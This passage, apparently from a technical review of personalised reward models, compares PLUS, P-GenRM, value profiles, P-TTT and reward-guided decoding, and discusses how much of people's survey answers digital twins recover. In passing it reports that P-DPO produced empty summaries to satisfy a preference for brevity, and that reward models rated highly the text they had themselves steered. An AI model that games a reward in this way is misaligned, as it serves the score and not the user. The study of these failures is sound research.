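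With two qualities, PLUS did as well as a model that knew each user's type. With four, it recovered about half of the possible gain. A stronger summariser did not make up for the lack of this training. When GPT-4o wrote the summaries and only the reward model was trained on them, accuracy with two qualities was 59.3 per cent, even with a reward model six times as large.

The PRISM result is much weaker. PLUS gained 3.1 points over the ordinary pooled model, but only 1.1 points over the best model without personal information. That model, distributional preference learning, estimates how much people's reactions to a reply vary, and it reached 61.8 per cent. Nam and colleagues also report that PLUS and the other personalised models performed poorly on participants who were absent from the training data. The improvement of "11–77%" in their abstract comes entirely from artificial users.

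Larger models were also given a PLUS summary of a PRISM participant and asked which of two replies that participant had preferred. For 308 new participants, the summary raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9 to 72.1 per cent, while GPT-4.1 scored 74.35 per cent with or without it. Several of the published summaries describe tastes that most people share, such as a liking for detailed and balanced answers, so the summaries may have helped GPT-4o by describing what people generally like, which GPT-4.1 could already predict. Giving the models another participant's summary would be a simple way to test this.

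### Writing out the reasons for a score

A fixed summary can miss preferences that depend on the situation, such as wanting short answers while driving and fuller ones at home. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, therefore have the reward model write a new analysis for each question. The analysis describes the user, derives weighted criteria, and scores each reply against them. When one PRISM participant asked for music recommendations, 30 of the 100 points were for helpfulness and 10 for creativity. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, 15 points were for exploring several viewpoints.

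P-GenRM learns to write these analyses in three stages. It first imitates examples from OpenAI's o3 model, after a filter has removed unsuitable ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for both the analysis and the result:

reward = 0.5 × (how well the analysis covers the user's stated or inferred criteria) + 1 × (1 if the preferred reply scores higher, otherwise 0)

Another language model judges the coverage. In the last stage, training includes more and more difficult comparisons, and only the result counts.

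Because each analysis is partly a guess, P-GenRM can write several and average the scores. It can also use the preferences of similar users, much as collaborative filtering does. Zhang and colleagues group users into 50 clusters by their inferred preferences, find the users in the nearest cluster who most resemble the current one, and score the replies for those users too. The final score is the user's own average plus the similar users' average, so the two count equally.

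The test data come from a benchmark limited to difficult cases where personal taste seems to matter. They cover 720 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. All the results below use Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no history | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Untrained judge, past choices in the prompt | 58.5% | 56.2% |
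| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one analysis | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 analyses for the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 for the user and 8 for similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Putting past choices in the prompt improved the untrained judge by two to four points, but it still scored well below a pooled model that had no information about the user. P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and by two on PRISM, before any averaging. Some of that lead may come from P-GenRM reasoning in writing before it gives a score, which the pooled model doesn't do, rather than from the history. A version of P-GenRM with the same training but no history would separate the two effects, but the reported ablations remove stages of training instead.

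P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8 per cent with one past choice, 64.6 with two, 72.7 with three and 72.5 with four, which is indirect evidence that the history matters. With fewer than three choices, it did worse than the pooled model. Oddly, the third choice added about eight points and the fourth added nothing.

The evidence that borrowing from similar users improves accuracy is weak. Using 16 analyses for the user and eight for similar users was more accurate than using 32 for the user by less than half a percentage point, which is smaller than the standard errors of 1.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.7 on PRISM. Borrowing did reach that accuracy with fewer analyses. But when Zhang and colleagues relied on eight similar users alone, accuracy fell to 66.9 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 57.7 per cent on PRISM.

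### How much does a written profile preserve?

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much useful detail is lost when a person's history is summarized. They gave some of a person's ratings to a language model, which wrote a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, then learned to predict the person's other ratings from this profile. For comparison, they trained versions that received the original ratings, demographic details or nothing about the person. No one in the test set appeared in the training data.

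Their measure is the reduction in prediction error:

usable information = loss without information about the person − loss with it

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.90 with their original ratings and 0.93 with a profile written from those ratings. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.10 and the profile reduces it by 0.07, so the profile preserves 70 per cent of the usable information in the ratings.

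On four large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the original ratings gave. This is not the share of a person's values that a profile captures, or the share of their answers that it predicts. If the original ratings had barely improved the predictions, a profile could preserve most of that improvement and still be nearly useless.

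The four datasets cover American political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and moral judgements. In the moral judgements dataset, each "rater" is a single value, right or duty rather than a person. Sorensen and colleagues also used PRISM, but its sample was small and the results were too noisy for firm comparisons.

Demographic details usually helped little, except on the opinion survey, where political affiliation predicted answers well and demographics outperformed the profiles. In a small test on PRISM, Zhang and colleagues also found that adding demographics to o3's prompt raised accuracy only from 62.4 to 63.3 per cent, while a participant's written instructions for an AI raised it to 64.2.

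A person's profile may also be less specific to them than it appears. Sorensen and colleagues replaced the individual profiles with eight shared ones and assigned each person the one that fit best. For political opinions and toxicity, this worked about as well as giving everyone their own profile. The shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements, where opinions may not fall into so few groups.

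A written profile loses some of the information in a person's history, but people can read it. To test whether the profiles affect predictions in a way that makes sense, Sorensen and colleagues showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. For example, one profile might stress the collective good and the other individual liberty, with opposite predictions about refusing a vaccine. Gemini matched them correctly 80 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. But the test used the profiles whose predictions differed most, and no human readers took part.

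Readable profiles also let users correct mistakes, which are likely because different values can lead to the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting users edit their profiles, and Nam and colleagues suggest the same for PLUS summaries. Neither team tested whether editing improves predictions or whether people would do it.

### Does the model use which reply won?

Raw past comparisons keep detail that a summary loses, but a model also has to use them properly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) that small reward models mostly fail to do so. They trained the models with past comparisons in the prompt, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of those comparisons without changing the replies. If Ana's history showed her choosing short replies over long ones, it would now show the opposite, and the model's prediction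 for a new pair should change too.

Wang and colleagues used simulated users, so they could check what each swap implied. They kept a swap only if every simulated user who fitted the new labels would prefer the other reply, and they counted only predictions that had been correct before the swap. The models changed their prediction in just 14 per cent of these cases.

The models made some use of the history. With two types of user, past comparisons raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48 to 97 per cent, but it reached only 53 per cent on new data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on other cues in the text, such as which questions the user had asked. Instructing the models to attend to the labels did not reliably help. It raised the rate of changed predictions from 7 to 9 per cent with two types of user but lowered it from 21 to 8 per cent with four.

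These models had 0.5 or 1 billion parameters and received only four past comparisons, so the result may not apply to much larger assistants. Even a small model can use the labels when the contrast is obvious. In one of Nam and colleagues' tests, half the artificial users preferred replies about cats and half preferred replies about dogs. A 0.5-billion-parameter model given raw examples predicted every choice correctly. When the subject changed to birds and rabbits, its accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, while PLUS reached 93.7 per cent.

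Wang and colleagues' remedy, called P-TTT, stores the comparisons in temporary weights instead of the prompt. This is a form of test-time training, which changes some of a model's weights while it is in use. For each past comparison, P-TTT updates a weight matrix W inside the reward model:

W ← W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The lists k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected replies. The list v points in a direction associated with high scores, and η sets the size of the step. The score of a new reply with representation k changes in proportion to (k⁺ − k⁻) · k, summed over the past comparisons, so it rises if the reply is more like the chosen replies than the rejected ones and falls if the reverse is true.

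Suppose the representation consists only of brevity and warmth, and Ben chose reply A (1.0, 0.2) over reply B (0.3, 1.0). The difference is (0.7, −0.8). If the constants multiply to 1, a new reply at (0.9, 0.1) gains 0.55 points and one at (0.2, 0.8) loses 0.50. Reversing Ben's choice reverses both signs. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds in general for a simplified single-layer model. The shared model's score can still outweigh the personal adjustment, so the prediction may not change when the choice is reversed. In their experiments, it changed in 78 per cent of cases.

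P-TTT was also more accurate. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Simulated users | Past pairs in prompt | Meta Reward Modeling | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, differing over one quality each | 53.3% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| Four types, differing over one quality each | 60.5% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| 120 users, each a mixture of ten reward models | 51.1% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

These tests include no choices made by real people, and the comparison with rival methods depends heavily on the set-up. With two types of user, PLUS scored 51.8 per cent here, against 69.4 per cent in Nam and colleagues' own test with a reward model of the same size. The pooled model also scored lower here, at 49.9 per cent against 58.1, so the two versions of the test were evidently not equally hard.

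### Prompts compared with learned parameters

Putting a history in the prompt requires no training for each user, but the model has to process the added text every time. Wang and colleagues found that scoring replies with past comparisons in the prompt took about 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as with P-TTT. Fine-tuning the reward model for the user took six to ten times as long as P-TTT, partly because Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning for every prediction. A company could fine-tune once for each customer and store the result, but as Du and colleagues point out, it would then have to keep, load and update a separate set of weights for each one. The short lists of user weights in LoRe or PAL take much less space to store.

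A prompt can include a new user's first choice as soon as they make it, but P-GenRM's results with one and two choices show that this does not make the prediction accurate. Methods that learn personal weights also need some choices from a new user, though a good shared starting point helps.

Text is far easier to inspect than weights. A user can read "prefers detailed explanations" and object to it, but can't interpret a weight of 0.8 on an unnamed base score. However, a readable history shows only what information the model received. In the label-swapping test, the prompt clearly marked which replies the user had chosen, but the predictions mostly failed to reflect those choices.

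Deletion is also simpler with prompts than with personal weights. If Ana deletes an old conversation, the developer can leave it out of her next prompt, but must also rewrite any summary based on it. With personal weights, the developer has to fit them again without the deleted data. This takes little work for a short list of numbers or for P-TTT, which can rebuild its temporary weights from the remaining comparisons. If the developer had already trained a shared model on Ana's conversation, neither approach removes what that model learned from it. The developer would have to retrain the shared model or find another way to remove the conversation's influence.

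## How much of a choice is personal, and how much of that do models recover?

On PRISM, the personalised models described so far beat pooled ones by a few points at best. Either people's choices contain little that is both personal and stable, or the models fail to pick it up. Researchers need repeated answers from the same people to tell which, because repetition separates stable preferences from noise.

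*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves. The first three asked 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and many other topics, and the fourth repeated 88 of them. The study then built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1-mini the person's other answers and having it predict the 88. The twins were 71.7 per cent accurate. By the same measure, the participants' own answers on the two occasions agreed 81.7 per cent, so the twins were about 88 per cent as accurate as the participants' own earlier answers.

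Ahn and colleagues show that a prediction can achieve such a score without any information about the individual, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that the model captured these people well.

### Predicting the average answer

Suppose Ana answers four questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model simply predicts the average answer to each.

| Question | Average answer (the model's prediction) | Ana's answer | Ana's deviation |
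|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| 2 | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | −5 |

The model would make the same predictions for anyone, but they miss Ana's answers by 7.5 points on average, which counts as 92.5 per cent accuracy. They also correlate at 0.94 with her answers across the four questions, because she gives high answers where most people do.

Ahn and colleagues therefore subtract each item's mean from both the answers and the predictions. Ana's answers become the deviations in the last column, while the model's predictions all become 0 and no longer correlate with anything. For a real model, they pool the deviations across all people and questions, then square the correlation between the predicted and actual deviations. This gives the share of the variance in the actual deviations that the predictions can explain.

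A second test shuffles the predictions so that each person gets those made for somebody else. The predictions for each question keep the same average and spread. If the score stays the same, it did not depend on matching predictions to the right people.

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that supported using language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared the model's predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how accurate it would have been to predict each question's average answer for every participant.

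### Four datasets

Ahn and colleagues examined predictions that earlier studies had released, or that they generated with those studies' models, for four datasets:

- Twin-2K-500, from which they used 49 of the repeated questions.
- A "megastudy" in which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation.
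- ANES, a survey about the 2016 American election, from which they used four questions on party, ideology, patriotism and interest in politics.
- SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. The test used 40 experiments that had played no part in the model's training.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | Variance in deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
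| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the language models in all four datasets, but it had the advantage of being based on other participants' answers to the same question, which the models did not have. The models sometimes misjudged the average badly. In one Twin-2K-500 question, a vaccine with a 5 per cent risk of death protects against a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it. About 45 per cent of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of their twins did.

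In the megastudy, the models predicted something about individuals, but very little. Their predictions explained 4.4 per cent of the variance in deviations when matched to the right people, and never more than 0.04 per cent in 10,000 shuffles. The item mean's higher accuracy therefore does not show that the personal information was useless.

### Stable differences and noise

Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to estimate how much of the variance in deviations is noise. They compared answers that the same people had given about four weeks apart and found that 61.2 per cent of the variance was stable, with 54.8 points coming from the person-by-item part and 6.4 from the person effect. The remaining 38.8 per cent was noise, so a model that explains 5 per cent of the variance leaves most of the stable part unexplained.

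The stable share, or test-retest ceiling, is the most that any prediction could explain if the noise is unpredictable. GPT-4.1-mini explained about 9 per cent of this share. It recovered roughly a third of the person effect but only a tenth of the person-by-item effect, which is the part that can change a choice.

Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered only 58 per cent of the person-by-item part because those answers contain noise too. With 54.8 points of stable variance and about 37.5 of momentary noise, a single earlier answer should recover 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or 59 per cent.

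Suppose a model has to predict which of two random people gave the higher answer to a question. If answers and predictions follow a bell-shaped distribution, the percentages for Twin-2K-500 correspond roughly to the following accuracies.

| Basis of the prediction | Variance in deviations explained | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean only | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the person's other answers | 5.3% | 57% |
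| The person's earlier answer to the same question | 37% | 71% |
| Perfect knowledge of the stable part | 61.2% | 79% |

The ceiling is an estimate and may be too high. Some participants may have remembered their answers from a few weeks before, which would make their opinions look more stable than they are. But GPT-4.1-mini's 5.3 per cent would still be well below the ceiling unless memory accounted for most of the agreement between their earlier and later answers.

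### Is the information missing, or does the model fail to use it?

More personal information helped somewhat. In the megastudy, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1 per cent of the variance in deviations with no information about the person, 2.2 per cent with demographics and 4.4 per cent with the full survey record. Other models did no better than GPT-4.1 when given the full record, including GPT-5 at 2.2 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8 per cent. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

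To find out how much more could be predicted from the records, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted inputs and penalizes large weights. For each question, they trained it on some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict other participants' answers. It explained 15.4 per cent of the variance in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0 per cent in the megastudy, compared with 5.3 and 4.4 per cent for the language models.

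The comparison is unequal, because the regression had hundreds or thousands of answers to the same question it was predicting. If thrifty people favour a certain option, the regression can learn this from the data, while the language model has to infer it from the wording. Still, the result shows that the records contained useful information that the language models did not use. Even the regression reached only a quarter of the ceiling in Twin-2K-500, although a more flexible method might extract more from the same records.

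Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant answers in a long record. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) studied the Twin-2K-500 questions about whether participants would buy a product at a given price. Its system selected seven earlier questions, four about restraint in spending and three about liking unusual brands, and wrote rules for when each should affect the prediction. When GPT-5.4-nano received this selection instead of the whole transcript, its accuracy rose from 57 to 62 per cent against one wave of answers and from 56 to 63 per cent against the other. Participants gave the same answer in both waves 85 per cent of the time.

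The test covered only 30 people and 20 products. The system had learned its rules from 20 other participants' purchase decisions, so some of the gain could come from a better estimate of how often people buy things in general.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains from retrieving relevant answers in a long-running Dutch survey. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of people's later answers with no personal information, 50.7 per cent with background details, 52.1 per cent when a written profile was added, and 53.1 per cent when the prompt also included the past answers closest in meaning to the new questions. Predictions were worst for questions on which people varied most and for people with unusual answers, where personal information should matter most. The baseline was the model's own guess rather than the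 most common human answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning about the individual.

Fine-tuning on human answers did not solve the problem either. In the megastudy, it raised the spread of predictions for each question from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the person-by-item variance that GPT-4.1 recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. The fine-tuned model gave more varied answers but did not match them to the right individuals. In Twin-2K-500, the person-by-item variance that GPT-4.1-mini recovered fell from 5.7 points to 0.5.

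SocSci210 suggests one reason. A fine-tuned model explained 7.6 per cent of the variance in deviations in the experiments it had been trained on. In new experiments it explained only 0.7 per cent, less than the 1.8 per cent explained by an untuned GPT-4o-mini. The fine-tuned model had learned about particular questions, and perhaps memorized some answers, but had not become better at predicting individuals in general.

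### The case for digital twins

Peng and colleagues report two measures for the megastudy that seem to disagree. Accuracy is based on the average distance between a person's answer and the prediction. The correlation is computed across people for each question, so predicting the question's average answer for everyone cannot raise it.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
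|---|---|---|
| Full survey record | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Going from demographics to the full record raised the correlation by about a third but left accuracy almost unchanged. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen, using the example of two people who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model with only demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model with the full records might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but the second pair puts the people in the right order.

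The same distinction resolves the apparent conflict over Twin-2K-500. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the original test, the twins reached 89 per cent of the participants' own consistency, and the item mean reached 93 per cent. The twins' figure is correct, but most of it reflects what people have in common. Scores on this scale can exceed 100 per cent, because a person's earlier answer contains noise and perfect knowledge of their stable opinions would predict their later answers better.

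The strongest evidence that language models can predict individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The first version of the study reported that simulations of the participants matched their survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders could not tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

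The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. It leaves out test questions that overlap substantially with the interview or with other survey questions, and it reports how well guessing the most common answer does.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with other survey answers | 69.3% |
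| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B with both | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone reaches 75 per cent of the participants' own consistency, so a good part of the headline figure again comes from what people share. But personal information adds a lot here. With both the interview and the survey answers, Claude Opus 5.5 closed two-thirds of the remaining gap, whereas GPT-4.1-mini on Twin-2K-500 fell short of the item mean.

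A better model may explain some of the difference, but the questions probably matter too. In Park and colleagues' study, the same model predicted choices in economic games with real money no better from the same interview and survey answers than from demographics. The average error was 0.29 with the answers and 0.27 with demographics, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own repeated choices.

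Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500. The person-by-item part that GPT-4.1-mini recovered was 13.4 per cent of the variance in deviations for ten questions about policy support, but only 0.4 per cent for 29 questions outside that task. The stable person-by-item part was about equally large in both sets. Religion and party help a good deal in predicting someone's views on abortion or immigration, but much less in predicting how they will judge a gamble. In the megastudy, however, correlations were lower for political questions than for others.

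Fine-tuning also worked better for Park and colleagues, raising the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. Their model was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. The ridge regression had the same advantage, which disappears when the question is new.

### From survey questions to an assistant's replies

Most of an assistant's replies are new, so the results on new experiments are more relevant to assistants than those on familiar questions. But a personalised reward model trains on many people's choices between replies, and its history of a user consists of similar choices. GPT-4.1-mini had neither advantage in Twin-2K-500, so such reward models could recover more than the tenth of the person-by-item part that it recovered.

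The 61.2 per cent ceiling does not apply directly to judgments of replies either, because it comes from questions with ordered answers, many of them about risk, fairness or policy. People may agree more about the quality of a reply than about deportations, in which case personal taste would explain less of their choices.

Choosing between two similar replies may also be noisier than answering a survey question. If Ana's personal reactions to two items are unrelated, the difference between her scores has twice the stable person-by-item variance and twice the noise of a single score. With the Twin-2K-500 figures, 59 per cent of the variance in the difference would be stable. But two replies to the same prompt often share most of their content. If her personal reactions to them have a correlation of 0.8, most of the stable variance cancels, leaving 2 × 54.8 × (1 − 0.8), or about 22 points, while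 the noise remains at 2 × 37.5, or 75 points. Only 23 per cent of the variance in the difference would then be stable, even though Ana's tastes are just as stable as before.

The small gains on PRISM could mean that people's choices contain little stable personal taste for models to recover, that models miss much of what is there, or both. The PRISM data can't distinguish these explanations because participants rated each reply only once. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show people the same pairs of replies again some weeks later and count how often they made the same choice.

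## Do gains in predicting choices carry over to what an assistant writes?

In most tests so far, a model had to pick which of two finished replies a person preferred. An assistant has to write the reply, and there is little evidence yet that predicting a person's choices better leads to replies that suit them better. The most direct test found almost no connection, although problems with its design limit what it can show.

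For a recommender system, the step from prediction to action is short. If a film service can predict Joe's ratings, it sorts its films by predicted rating and shows him the top of the list. An assistant works under different conditions:

| | Recommending films or posts | Writing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed catalogue, such as Netflix's 17,000 films | Any text |
| Other people's reactions to the same item | Often thousands | Usually none |
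| One person's history | Hundreds of ratings, or thousands of views, clicks and skips | Often a few dozen comparisons |
| Use of the score | Putting existing items in order | Deciding what to write |

A fixed catalogue also limits the damage from a wrong score. At worst, the service shows Joe a film he dislikes, and other people's ratings of that film make a large error less likely. An assistant that searches for high-scoring text can produce something unlike any reply people have judged, and its score may be meaningless. For example, P-DPO produced empty summaries, which satisfied a recorded preference for brevity.

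### From a score to a reply

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that using reinforcement learning to train a separate version of the assistant for each user costs too much when there are many users. They also consider best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several replies, too slow, so they study reward-guided decoding, which uses the score to guide each reply as the assistant writes it.

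At each step, the language model proposes a few likely next words, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

log p(word | text so far) + w · r(text so far + word)

Each candidate word's total is log p + w·r, where p is the language model's probability for the word, r is the score from the user's reward model, and w sets how much that score counts. Suppose a reply to Ana begins "To cut your heating bill," and the language model gives "consider" a probability of 0.5 and "first" a probability of 0.3. Ana likes concrete steps, so her reward model scores the two continuations 0.1 and 0.8. With w = 1, the totals are −0.59 and −0.40, so the reply continues with "first". With w = 0.5, they are −0.64 and −0.80, so the reply continues with "consider", as it would without the reward model.

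The method is harder for a reward model than choosing between finished replies. The model was trained on complete texts but has to score fragments, and one badly scored word can change the rest of the reply.

Rezk and colleagues therefore add a second measure, policy accuracy. They score each reply in a pair of finished replies by combining the assistant's average log-probability per word with the reward. Policy accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply scores higher. It tests whether the formula that guides the assistant's writing favours the right text, but the assistant doesn't write anything during the test.

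### Accurate scores, unchanged text

The study compared LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL, P-DPO and a simple method that trains a small network for each user with several pooled reward models. It tested each method on new users after adapting it to some of their choices. The figures here are from the first version of the paper, dated December 2025, which Rezk and colleagues revised in January 2026. The table gives policy accuracy with the largest assistant tested on each dataset.

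| Method | TL;DR: reward-model accuracy | TL;DR: policy accuracy | PRISM: reward-model accuracy | PRISM: policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 73.7% | 60.3% | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% | 66.0% | 57.6% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% | 68.4% | 63.8% |
| Small network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 58.0% |

On the TL;DR summaries, some personalised models beat the pooled one. PAL had the highest reward-model accuracy, at 87.0 per cent, but it does not work with reward-guided decoding. Only LoRe also did well on policy accuracy. Without any reward, the assistant's own probabilities favoured the preferred summary 64.6 per cent of the time, so adding any of the other rewards in the table made the combined score worse.

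These summaries may be an easy case. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences as binary and stylistic, and they report accuracies far above the 66 to 70 per cent that LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling reached when predicting real annotators' choices. The users may have had simulated tastes for long or short summaries, as in some earlier experiments.

On PRISM, every personalised model scored below the pooled model's 77.9 per cent, with accuracies from 52.8 to 74.3. Rezk and colleagues also report that LoRe's released code did not reproduce its published gain, which is consistent with the programming error that Eldagla and colleagues found. The exact figures should be treated with caution, because other teams' pooled models scored between about 59 and 65 per cent on PRISM. Rezk and colleagues also used only part of the test data, since policy accuracy takes a lot of compute. Two of their policy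 accuracies, 56.83 and 57.55 per cent, match 79 and 80 out of 139, the number of new participants, so the test may have contained only one pair for each participant. The standard error for a sample of that size is about four points. The pooled model still came first on the full test data.

The study uses Kendall's τ to measure how often the two measures rank a pair of methods in the same order. A τ of 1 means that they always agree, and 0 means that they agree on half the pairs. The values were 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, so the two measures agreed on 54 to 66 per cent of the pairs. These correlations are imprecise because the study compared fewer than ten methods on each dataset. Rezk and colleagues also stress that VPL had the highest policy accuracy on PRISM despite its lower reward-model accuracy, but it did so only with their two smaller assistants. With the two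 larger ones, the pooled model was slightly ahead.

To test the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues built a third dataset, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. The assistant receives an abstract and writes a title, which the program compares with the real one using ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share. If the real title is "Learning User Preferences from Few Comparisons" and the assistant writes "Learning Preferences from Pairwise Comparisons", the titles share four words, which is four-fifths of the assistant's title and two-thirds of the real one. The usual score is the harmonic mean of these two fractions, here 73 out of 100. A title such as "What a Handful of Choices Tells Us about a Reader" would score 0, even if the researcher would have liked it just as much.

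The dataset also provides preference pairs. The researcher's own title counts as preferred, and the rejected title comes from another researcher's paper on a similar subject. With a 7-billion-parameter assistant, the results were:

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward, no examples | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| Pooled model, reward averaged over all words | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
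| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

LoRe's reward model was almost 20 points less accurate than the pooled one, but the titles produced with each scored the same. The pooled model with the highest policy accuracy produced some of the worst titles. Across all the methods and assistant sizes, neither reward-model accuracy nor policy accuracy correlated positively with ROUGE-1.

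Putting retrieved examples in the prompt produced the best titles only with the larger assistants, starting at 3 billion parameters. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion, the best reward-guided methods scored about 1.5 points higher.

### Why a model should not judge its own output

Rezk and colleagues show that when there is no real title to compare with, using a reward model's scores to judge whether its guidance helped can be misleading. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9 per cent of the time, although their ROUGE-1 score was only half a point higher. GenARM, a reward model designed to score text word by word, favoured the titles it had guided 99.8 per cent of the time, although their ROUGE-1 score was slightly lower than that of unguided ones.

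This happens because the guidance selects words that raise the score. If Ana's reward model overvalues numbered lists, the assistant will write more of them, and the same model will then rate the result highly. Such a test shows that the guidance raised the score, but not whether the score was wrong. PRISM and TL;DR have no text written by the users to compare the output with, so Rezk and colleagues needed Pref-LaMP.

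### How far the result reaches

Pref-LaMP's preference pairs are a weak test of personal taste because the rejected title belongs to a different paper. A model can often find the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, which would explain why pooled models with no information about the researcher reached 85 per cent. The 20-point gap therefore mostly reflects how well the models match titles to abstracts, and the test doesn't show how a better model of someone's taste would have affected the writing.

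The reward may also have had little influence on the text. LoRe, the pooled model and an averaged version of the small per-user networks had accuracies of 66, 85 and 67 per cent, but their ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.05 points of one another with every size of assistant. If the three reward models had steered the writing, the scores would probably have differed more. If the language model's own probabilities decided nearly every word, as in the heating example with w = 0.5, these scores are a poor measure of the rewards' quality. VPL's scores, by contrast, varied by about 14 points between training runs, which suggests that the guidance ruined the text in some runs.

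Rezk and colleagues tested only one way of using a score to guide the writing. Accuracy might matter more in best-of-N sampling, where the reward model scores finished replies, as it was trained to do. P-DPO trains the assistant itself, so no score has to guide the writing. The assistant trained this way ranked the real title higher in 78 per cent of pairs, but the titles it wrote scored 40.7, against 40.3 for the smallest assistant without any training. The reward models had at most half a billion parameters and the assistants at most 7 billion, so the result may not apply to much larger systems.

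Paper titles are also an odd measure of personal style. A title has perhaps a dozen words, most of which depend on the paper's subject, and co-authors often choose it together. ROUGE measures how closely an assistant's wording matches what someone wrote, which is different from whether they would like the assistant's reply. Even the gain from including a researcher's past titles in the prompt may not be personal, because those examples also show the assistant how long titles in the field usually are and what they sound like. Comparing this with the gain from another researcher's titles on the same subject would show how much of it is personal.

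### A benchmark that reports a stronger link

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a list of criteria that a good answer for that user should meet. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer using the criteria and another meant to avoid them. A reward model passes if it picks the first.

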